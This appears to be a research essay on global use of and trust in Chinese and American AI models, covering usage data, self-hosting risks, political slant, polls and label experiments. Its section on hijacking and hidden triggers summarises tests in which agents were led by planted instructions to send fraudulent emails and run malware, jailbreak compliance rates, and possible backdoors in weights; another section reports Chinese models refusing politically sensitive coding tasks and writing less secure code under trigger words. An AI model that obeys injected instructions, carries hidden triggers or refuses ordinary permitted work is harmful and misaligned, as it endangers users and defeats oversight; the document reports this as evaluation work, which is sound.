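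Papers that use only one family of models are the best evidence of researchers' preferences, because the researchers had to choose. The share of these papers using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. By then, 44.0% used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen. Llama's share had fallen from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%, and Mistral's was below 1%. Open-weight use grew mainly because the use of Chinese models grew.

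Dunivin then grouped the papers by whether their first or last author worked at a Chinese institution, and adjusted for the date and the research field. The estimates for 2026 are:

| Authors | Chinese open-weight model | Other open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No visible link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Researchers without a link to China therefore still choose other open-weight models about twice as often as Chinese ones. Their use of Chinese models has grown quickly, from 0.3% in 2023, but Chinese models don't lead among these researchers as they do in global download counts.

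Distrust could be part of the reason, but so could language, habit, advice from colleagues, or which models a university pays for, and Dunivin can't separate their effects. The table's data are also incomplete, because Dunivin could find the authors' country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone, compared with 77% of single-family papers overall. If the missing Qwen users work mostly outside China, the gap between the two groups is smaller than it looks. Published papers lag behind practice, so the results largely predate the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

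### Open-weight models against closed ones

Leading among open-weight models is a smaller achievement if most people use closed ones. OpenRouter is the best public source for comparing the use of open-weight and closed models. Software developers use it to buy access to hundreds of both kinds through a single account, and can easily switch between them.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) covers OpenRouter's daily figures from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens, received about 96% of the revenue, and cost about six times as much per token as open-weight models. The open-weight models in use scored, on average, 90% as high as the closed ones on the science test GPQA. In one week in September, closed models from the ten largest developers brought in $4.2 million and open-weight ones $142,000.

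Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers would save by switching to open-weight models from closed models that cost more and scored lower. Customers on OpenRouter would have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of what they spent. Scaled up to a market of about $35 billion, the saving would be $24.8 billion a year. Other ways of estimating the market's size gave a range of $20 billion to $48 billion.

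The real saving is probably smaller. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that companies build a lot around a closed model, so switching is costly in the short run. The estimate leaves out that cost and assumes that benchmark scores measure what customers need. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones like GPQA, so some customers who seemed to be overpaying were probably getting a better model. The estimate also scales up from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market, so any peculiarity of its users is multiplied more than a hundredfold.

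Nagle and Yue argue that this last problem makes their estimate conservative, because people who join a marketplace for switching models should be more willing than others to try open-weight ones. They list switching costs, brand loyalty and aversion to foreign models as possible reasons for the low use, but can't tell from their data how much each contributes. Most of the strongest open-weight models at the time were Chinese, so customers avoiding China would often have made the same choice as those avoiding open-weight models.

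A second group of economists, quoted by whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, similarly found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of equal measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%.

By mid-2026, open-weight models had overtaken closed models in token use on OpenRouter. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a blog post from that time by the venture investor Tunguz, put them at 69.1% of the tokens it could classify. Spending has probably changed less. If open-weight models still cost about 16% as much per token as closed models, as they did in 2025, they would account for only about a quarter of spending.

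Chinese models averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 and passed 30% every week from early February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis of twelve months of the platform's data, found that they overtook American models around 19 March, stayed ahead, and reached almost two-thirds of use in July. DeepSeek became the most used developer in June, after it released V4. Mistral had 0.6% of the year's traffic.

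The newest figures are slightly lower. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens in a week in September, and American models 21.8 trillion. Its *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the Chinese figure at 111 trillion of 210 trillion, or 53%, in the week to 22 November. These country totals seem to include only the most popular models, so the true Chinese share could be higher.

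Price is the most likely explanation for Chinese models' growing share of OpenRouter traffic. An OpenRouter employee cited by The Decoder said Chinese open-weight models were 60% to 90% cheaper. Free access explains little of the growth, since JDN calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic. OpenRouter's total traffic also grew almost 18-fold in eleven months, so Chinese models could gain share from new work without many customers leaving Claude or GPT.

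These shares don't represent the whole market, because OpenRouter leaves out ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, and large companies often buy directly from the developer. JDN notes that OpenAI has never ranked first on the platform, probably because its customers go to OpenAI itself. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because its user base is limited and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to buy elsewhere. Its rankings can also change quickly. Within about a month of its release in December 2025, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had 27% of the open-weight tokens in Lambert and Brand's data, but almost no downloads.

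OpenRouter's token counts also show who made a model but not who ran it. In 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, which by default spreads requests among them according to price. A customer who picks DeepSeek may therefore be sending data to an American host or to one in Hangzhou. The growth in token use of Chinese models is good evidence that many developers accept Chinese weights, but it doesn't show how many would accept a Chinese server.

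## Which risks of a foreign provider remain when you run the model yourself?

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines no longer sends data to China, and nobody in China can switch its copy off. But DeepSeek or Alibaba trained the weights, so any political slant or tendency to write bad code comes with them. The company also still depends on the developer for the next version.

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argued during the 2026 debate in Washington that the safety question is "who owns and operates" the server, and not who made the model, as Semafor reported. This might reassure American companies that worry about their data going to China. It is less clear that it covers everything else people might mean when they say they don't trust a Chinese model. For someone outside China who uses a DeepSeek model, the main risks vary by route:

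| Risk | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's paid interface | Host in the user's own country | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data reach a foreign government | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone abroad ends the service | Yes | Yes | No, though the host can | No |
| Developer withholds later versions or tightens the licence | Less likely, since it can sell online access | Less likely, for the same reason | Yes | Yes |
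| Political slant and censorship | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the weights | Yes, in the weights |
| Insecure code or hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the weights | Yes, in the weights |
| Legal liability | DeepSeek's in part, but hard to enforce | The business answers to its customers | The contract divides it | Almost all the user's |

If the host is foreign, the first two risks come back, with the host's government in Beijing's place.

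### Risks that depend on the server

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and DeepSeek's privacy policy lets it share data with the authorities. Neither matters much if DeepSeek never receives the data, which self-hosting ensures as long as the software around the model doesn't send anything out. A company that hosts the weights itself could still leak prompts through an outside logging service. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to check whether prompts, answers or usage records leave their systems.

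Self-hosting a mid-sized model no longer requires a server room. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes laptops due in autumn 2026, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, that can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. That is the size of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, but less than a tenth the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

If an outside host ends its service, the customer can usually move to another company that offers the same weights.

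### The next version

Self-hosting can increase the risk of being left with an outdated model. Beijing's draft export controls would restrict online access less strictly than downloads, so a developer could offer its newest model online to everyone and leave self-hosters with the old one.

According to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to some of their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If they restricted online access too, app users would be cut off. Meinhardt and colleagues see no guarantee that the Chinese government will keep supporting open-weight models.

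Some national AI projects already depend on such releases. In March 2026, Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, which was partly funded with public money, as Japan's largest model. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Rakuten can keep using V3, which DeepSeek released two years ago. But if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, Rakuten would have to train more of its next model itself or build on another developer's model.

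A stricter licence has a similar effect, because it applies only to new releases. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) expects Chinese companies to create a different kind of dependence by giving the weights away and selling the cloud services and tools around them. A self-hoster that buys none of those products mostly avoids this.

### Political slant in the weights

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones in September 2025. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about China and counted how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones.

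The difference was much smaller in English. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Ticong adds that the pattern appears to be in the weights, so a different host would not remove it.

In December 2025, CAISI reported results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, using a larger set of questions than it had used for DeepSeek. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because the questions changed.

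The Department of Commerce, which oversees CAISI, has a stake in the results. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The administration's AI plan had asked CAISI to look for foreign influence, and the test counted only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it would not have detected an American slant. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and bias in the test doesn't easily explain the gap between the same model's Chinese and English answers.

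The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency paid for a broader but less quantitative study, *Guided Intelligence*. Colville, Yang and colleagues questioned models from ten companies in several languages, including models that non-Chinese companies had built on Chinese weights. Models from all ten companies showed some of what the researchers call information guidance, which covers both promoting an official view and leaving things out. They tested only models with Chinese origins, so the study doesn't show how often an American model would give a one-sided answer to similar questions.

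Censorship varied between versions of the same model and between languages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 discussed the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, while the newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Qwen3 defended China's conduct in Xinjiang when asked in English but cited criticism from Amnesty International in Thai and Hindi. CAISI found Kimi far more censored in Chinese than in English, so a buyer can't assume that any one language is free of censorship.

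Further training doesn't necessarily remove a model's political slant. Abeja, a Japanese company, built a model on Qwen2.5 with a government grant. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model eventually answered in Chinese, and one reply described it as a product of Alibaba Cloud that was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Its answer about the disputed Senkaku Islands changed when the question also included their Chinese name.

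Developers also publish "abliterated" versions of Chinese models, altered to stop them refusing requests. Colville and colleagues write that guidance persisted in altered versions of DeepSeek's model. Removing refusals makes a model answer, but its answers still reflect what it learned in training.

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A company that uses Qwen to sort invoices may never see an affected answer, but a school or a newspaper probably would.

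### Does a Chinese model write worse code for some users?

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether politically sensitive words in a prompt make a model's code less secure. CrowdStrike, an American security software company, gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks, each in 121 versions that differed in who wanted the code or where. It ran each version five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, and scored the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. It also tested two Western open-weight models for comparison.

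Botcrawl's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code* reported that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when prompts contained no sensitive words. Words such as "Uyghurs" or "Tibet" raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%, a relative increase that would take a 19% rate to about 28%. According to Botcrawl, CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without the app's filters, so a self-hoster should expect the same behaviour.

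CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that, as a side effect of political training, the model may have learned to link certain words with something bad and then behaved worse in general, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. This fits earlier CrowdStrike figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, in which the share of flawed code rose to 42.1% when the request came on behalf of Islamic State. Islamic State isn't a particular enemy of Beijing's in the way that Tibetan activists are, so R1 may write worse code for any group that its training has linked with something bad. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, commenting on those earlier figures, said people had worried about deliberately weakened code "largely without evidence".

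Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (5 June 2026) went further and recommended that the US government ban the models it tested. Booz Allen, a large American defence contractor, ran the study itself and says in it that it has invested in the tools needed to test foreign models, so it could profit from the demand such a ban would create.

The company compared four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Testers gave each model the same task with and without a phrase saying that the code was for a US federal agency, then compared how vulnerable the resulting code was. With the phrase, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% and MiniMax's by 20%, according to ThreatCluster's *Chinese AI Models Create Security Risks for US Code Development*. DeepSeek V4-Pro's score rose by 5%, Kimi's didn't change, and Claude's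 fell by 18%.

Only the result for Qwen3-Coder is large. A change of 5% could easily be noise, so two of the four Chinese models showed little or no effect. Claude was the only American model tested, so the study also can't separate the effect of the country from that of the company. Claude is also an expensive closed model, which we would expect to write safer code than a small open-weight one. A comparison with gpt-oss or Nvidia's Nemotron would have been more useful to buyers.

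Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, about 200 per model, spread over many tasks and descriptions of the user. It attributes the missing scores to refusals, but refusals seem too rare to account for the 70% of runs that were not scored. The five models' average refusal rates on the most politically sensitive tasks ranged from 2% to 80%, with a mean of about 35%.

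The refusals are better evidence of political influence. Booz Allen asked each model to build or check software for US agencies working on subjects that Beijing dislikes, such as an app for Chinese whistleblowers, and paired most of these requests with a similar one about Russia. SimIS's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that the Chinese models refused between 8% and 80% of the China-related tasks, while Claude refused 2%. The technical appendix says every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases" and accepted the Russian one, which can't be right if one of them refused only 8% of the China-related tasks.

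Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the evidence did not fully support the stronger claims in Booz Allen's report and that the prompts were unnatural. Few programmers begin a request by saying they work for a federal agency, although a company could put such a description into a coding tool's standing instructions. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally and describes the results as a snapshot from one experiment.

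The two studies give fairly good evidence that some but not all Chinese models write worse code in some politically charged contexts. They don't show sabotage. A company that uses R1 has more reason to worry about the flaws in 19% of the ordinary programs it wrote, which the company would need to catch whatever the prompt contained. Booz Allen warns that standard scanners missed many of the flaws it found, so a company that relies only on such scanners could miss similar flaws.

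### Hijacking and hidden triggers

A model's security matters most when it works as an agent, using tools such as email on a user's behalf. An attacker can hide instructions in a message or document the agent will read, and a vulnerable model may follow them. CAISI found that agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

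R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Any criminal can exploit either weakness, and neither benefits DeepSeek. Changing the host does little to fix them unless the host adds its own filters.

Not all Chinese models are this weak. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When software searched for new attacks designed for each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the closed American ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, while the American models had their developers' outer safety filters switched on. The comparison fairly reflects what customers get, but it doesn't show whether the American models' weights are safer by themselves.

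A developer could also, in principle, train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular word or situation. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen found such a planted trigger, but their results don't rule one out, because testers see only how a model responds to the prompts they try and can't read its weights as a programmer reads source code. Testers also need to repeat each prompt many times. Booz Allen points out that the same model can refuse a request on one attempt and write poor code for it on the next, so a buyer who tries each prompt once could easily miss a pattern.

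Open weights are easier to test than a closed model because outsiders can run as many tests as they like on a fixed copy without the developer knowing. The developer of a closed model can change it at any time. But nobody can certify that a model, including an American one, has no hidden trigger.

A model download can also include ordinary software. TechRepublic describes a flaw in Transformers, a popular Hugging Face program for loading models, that let a malicious configuration file run an attacker's code. This risk comes from whoever prepared the files, and that may be a volunteer with no connection to the model's developer.

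### Who pays when something goes wrong?

A company that self-hosts a model under the MIT License has nobody to sue if the model causes damage, because the licence disclaims all warranties and liability. An outside host at least offers a contract, although it may cover the service but not the quality of the answers.

Governments could shift more of this liability onto hosts. According to The Week's *AI*, the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. An ordinary cloud company couldn't honestly give that guarantee, since no test can rule out every hidden flaw. Such an order might therefore work much like a ban, even though the models would remain legal.

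### How far Sacks's argument holds

Sacks is right that running a model on a trusted server keeps data from its foreign provider and prevents the provider from ending the service. For a company that uses a Chinese model to summarise its own reports, data exposure and loss of service may well be the most serious risks.

Self-hosting offers less protection when the model is an agent that reads strangers' emails and has access to passwords, because moving R1-0528 to an American server doesn't change its weights. An August article from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the threats from Chinese models are real, but that they call for better evidence on how to manage them, not a ban. The test results suggest that the developer's country is a poor guide to the risks in the weights, so a buyer learns more by testing the exact version it plans to use. GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese,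 resisted attacks that R1-0528 did not, and Kimi K2.5 wrote equally secure code whether or not the prompt mentioned a federal agency.

Political slant is the main exception. Chinese law requires AI models to reflect "Core Socialist Values", as Booz Allen notes, so every Chinese developer faces similar pressure. The degree of slant still varies a lot between models and languages.

The evidence is thinnest for the newest models. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July but did not test its political answers or the security of its code.

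### American providers as foreign buyers see them

Buyers outside the United States face the same risks from American providers, and they can't avoid those risks by self-hosting the strongest American models, because the weights aren't available.

| Risk | Closed American model | Open-weight model on an American host | American open-weight model, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reach a foreign government | Yes | Yes, even on servers outside the US | No |
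| Someone abroad ends the service | Yes | Yes, but another host can run the same weights | No |
| Developer withholds later versions or tightens the licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political slant and censorship | Yes, and harder to study | Yes, depending on who trained the model | Yes, in the weights |
| Insecure code or hidden behaviour | Yes, and harder to study | Yes, depending on who trained the model | Yes, in the weights |
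| Legal liability | The contract divides it | The contract divides it | Almost all the user's |

The clearest case of withdrawal happened on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

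The letter gave no detailed reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic announced on 30 June, 18 days after the order, that the US government had lifted the restrictions. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Bove (2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

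The short interruption is only partly reassuring to a foreign customer, because the government showed it could cut off a commercial product worldwide within hours, and the customer had no say in when it would return. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and the company's Hong Kong shares rose by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). A company that had downloaded GLM-5.2, or an American model such as gpt-oss, would have lost nothing under an order like the one Anthropic received.

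Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a provider cut off foreigners without inconveniencing Americans, which might make a future order easier to keep in place.

The user's own government can also block access. China's internet regulator must approve every generative AI service offered to the public there, and Booz Allen notes that the regulator has approved none of the leading American models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's products are therefore not lawfully available in mainland China.

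Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can also demand, through legal process, data that an American provider controls, wherever the servers are. Microsoft's promise to keep a customer's data in Europe therefore doesn't exempt the data from these demands.

In the best-documented case involving a chatbot, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to give news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for their copyright lawsuit against the company, the Atlantic Council reports. OpenAI could comply only because it had kept the conversations. Anthropic now requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable to detect attempts to get around the safeguards. During those 30 days, a US court could order the company to hand the data over.

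American models can also be politically slanted. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the DeepSeek results alongside slanted answers from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. No American law imposes a political line on models as Chinese law does, so the slant is more likely to differ between companies. Slant is also harder for outsiders to study in a closed model, because they can question the model but can't examine its weights.

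A customer in Frankfurt that uses DeepSeek through Microsoft could move the same weights to a German host with no American parent or business. American authorities would then have no provider to compel, but the model's answers about Taiwan would not change.

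## Does a model's country of origin change what the public trusts and uses?

Most consumers never see who hosts a model or read its licence, so their opinions are usually about a brand or a country. In polls from 2025 and 2026, people trusted Chinese AI less than American AI overall, though people in several middle-income countries leaned towards China. People's choice of models only loosely matches these opinions. DeepSeek's share of use is highest where American services face restrictions, and most people who say they distrust American models use one anyway.

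### What people tell pollsters

The poll that dealt most directly with models came from Public First, a London consultancy, in June 2026 and covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Eight were advanced economies, including the United States, Germany and Japan, and seven were emerging ones, including India, Nigeria and Brazil (GZERO Media, 2026). People trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports overall net trust, the percentage who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them. Japan scored +22, the United States +16 and China −8, which put China tenth.

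Japan's first place suggests that many respondents were judging the country rather than its models, since few people outside Japan are likely to have used a Japanese model. China's models drew both strong trust and strong distrust, which its score doesn't show.

Public First did not poll in China, so China's score lacks a boost from a home audience. That probably explains only a little of the gap. Suppose the American score includes Americans' own answers, Americans gave their models +60, and every country counted equally. The other 14 countries would then average about +13, still 21 points above China.

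Respondents in 11 of the 15 countries thought China was ahead in AI. Futurism listed the exceptions as Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. The Next Web describes a clear majority in each of the 11, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce puts the figure at 40% or more in Canada, Britain and France, which could be well below half. These answers reflect reputation, since the strongest models in independent tests were American.

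Americans' own answers differed greatly between pollsters. In Public First's poll, 51% said the United States was ahead and 24% said China. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June and found the opposite order. Its report, *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), says 36% called China more advanced and 12% the United States, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which is a good reason to prefer its figures, but a difference this large should make us cautious about both polls.

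### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew has also asked people in many countries whether they trust China, the United States and the EU to regulate AI effectively. It reports medians, meaning the result for the middle country when all are ranked.

| Trusted to regulate AI | 25 countries, January to April 2025 | 12 countries, February to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
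| China | 27% | 43% |

The two Pew Research Center surveys have no country in common, so a difference between their results doesn't necessarily mean that China gained trust. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) included ten European countries. *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) included none and covered mostly middle-income countries. In the 2026 survey, China was the most trusted in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The Philippines was the only place where people trusted the United States more than both China and the EU.

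These answers provide little direct evidence about models, because someone could trust Beijing to regulate AI strictly and still refuse to use DeepSeek. They mostly reflect what people think of the country. In Peru, 57% of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. The same pattern held for the United States and the EU. In 2025, younger adults in 19 countries trusted China more than older adults did, and Europeans who supported right-wing populist parties trusted the United States more than other Europeans did.

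### Trust in brands

The American polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. They can answer "a lot", "some", "not much", "not at all" or "don't know". Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, gives the answers of US adults from March and April 2026, which add up as follows:

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
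| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | +21 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 |

Among the leading AI brands, only xAI scored lower than DeepSeek. Many more Americans distrust Meta AI than distrust DeepSeek, mainly because two-thirds have no opinion of DeepSeek. Among people with an opinion, half distrust DeepSeek, compared with 44% who distrust Meta AI and 28% who distrust Gemini. DeepSeek's Chinese origin may well hurt it, but the differences between American brands are at least as large as the gap between DeepSeek and the average American brand.

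Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. Net trust was +80 in Nigeria, +73 in India, +22 in Germany, +18 in the United States, +11 in Britain and +3 in Canada. People in about 20 countries trust ChatGPT more than Americans do, so low trust in it can't always come from distrust of foreign products. Americans may prefer American models to Chinese ones and still have more doubts about AI than Nigerians do.

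Net trust in ChatGPT rose by four to five points in Germany, France and Britain between April 2025 and April 2026, with no sign of a European backlash. Over the same period it fell by three points in Canada and 6.5 in Australia.

These surveys provide little evidence of how foreigners reacted when the US government cut off Anthropic's newest models on 12 June. Morning Consult's data stop in April, and Pew's international survey ended in May. Public First's results were published by 22 June, so it had probably done most of its interviews before the order.

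### Experiments with a changed label

A poll can't separate people's views of a country from their views of its products. Someone who distrusts DeepSeek may dislike the Chinese government or may have gotten a bad answer from the app. Researchers can separate the two by giving everyone the same product and changing only the country on the label. Any difference in how people judge or use it is then a country-of-origin effect.

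Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, ran an experiment with 403 American adults in April 2026. Participants rated their agreement with one of two statements: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid. They then read about a new model, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one, and rated how much they trusted it. Next, they debated the statement with the model for three rounds and rated their agreement again. All participants actually debated OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against their view.

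The Chinese label lowered human-like trust, the belief that the model is honest and cares about its users. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked a random person from each group, the one with the American model would report more of this trust about 57% of the time. The label made no difference to trust in the model's competence.

The label also did not change how far the model persuaded people. On average, participants in both groups moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the model's position, and the study was large enough to rule out all but a small difference between the groups. Liu and colleagues also analysed all 1,209 messages that participants wrote and found that only 10 insulted the model or its origin, split about evenly between the two labels.

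The result is strong evidence about persuasion but weaker evidence about adoption. Liu and colleagues paid people to talk to a model, so nobody could turn down the Chinese one or choose an American one instead. Participants also didn't share private documents, and lower trust in a model's honesty would matter most when people do. The researchers excluded 40 people who failed memory checks, including on the model's name or country, leaving 181 people in the American group and 222 in the Chinese one. If more of the exclusions came from the American group, the two groups may have differed slightly in other ways.

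Whether people care about a model's country may also depend on the topic. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Consumer Behaviour, reports four studies of whether consumers adopt AI-written content. Consumers were more likely to adopt content about their own country if a domestic AI had produced it, but they had no preference when the content was about a foreign country. The paper attributes this to a belief that a domestic AI handles domestic matters better.

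People didn't prefer domestic AI on every topic, as they would have if the preference came from simple loyalty. A Brazilian, for example, might want a Brazilian model to explain Brazilian tax law but not care which model writes a Japanese recipe. The preference probably matters little for programming and the many other uses of AI that aren't about any country. It also weakened when there was an effort to adapt the foreign AI to the local market. That might help a government that adapts a foreign open-weight model, as Singapore did with Qwen, though the studies didn't test this.

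A country label may matter more when people have to rely on the AI's judgment. In *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, Chua and Han (2026) ran an online experiment with AI fact-checkers from the United States and China and collected 139 responses. The fact-checker's country affected how credible participants found it, which in turn affected how believable they found the news it had flagged. The result depended on how much the issue mattered to participants, but not on their knowledge of AI.

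The country may have mattered for the fact-checker but not for Liu and colleagues' chatbot because a warning on a news story gives readers little to judge except its source, while people could weigh the chatbot's arguments for themselves. The fact-checker result comes from only 139 responses, though, and may not hold up in a larger study.

### What Chinese users think of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

Chinese users also tend to trust the model from their own country, but how much depends on what they think of their government. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product. The survey measured cognitive trust (confidence that the model is capable and reliable) and affective trust (a feeling that it understands and supports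 the user), each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, among people with low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Cognitive trust, among people with high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Affective trust, among people with low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Affective trust, among people with high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 |

DeepSeek's lead nearly vanishes among people who trust the government less. But respondents were comparing two real products, not taking part in an experiment, and DeepSeek may have been better in Chinese. ChatGPT users also had to find a way around China's restrictions. The survey left out anyone who refused to use foreign AI, and it began within weeks of R1's success, when national pride in DeepSeek was probably high.

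Interviews in Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* help to explain the link with government. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang spoke to 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025, and 17 strongly preferred Chinese tools, often because they wanted their data to stay in China. One office worker said a Chinese citizen could at least seek protection if something went wrong in China, but wouldn't know whom to call about a leak in the United States.

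Some users switched models for sensitive subjects. A graduate student used DeepSeek for most things but preferred ChatGPT for complaints about the university "because at least then the Chinese government won't know what I said". A lawyer found that Chinese models gave stock answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT named several. These users worried about which government could see their data and what it could do to them, and for some questions they worried more about their own. Someone in the United States who fears an American court order could use a foreign service for the same reason. The study covered only twenty people in one city, so it can't show how common such switching is.

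### Where people use DeepSeek

The best country-level figures come from Microsoft, which used anonymised device data to estimate AI use in the last three months of 2025. etnet gives DeepSeek's share in the places where it was highest, and AP's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) describes the pattern elsewhere.

| Place | DeepSeek's share | Conditions there |
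|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | American services are restricted |
| Belarus | 56% | American services are restricted |
| Cuba | 49% | American services are restricted |
| Russia | 43% | American services are restricted |
| Iran and Syria | 23–25% | American services are restricted |
| Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger | 11–14% | Many users are sensitive to price |
| North America and Europe | Low | American services are widely available |

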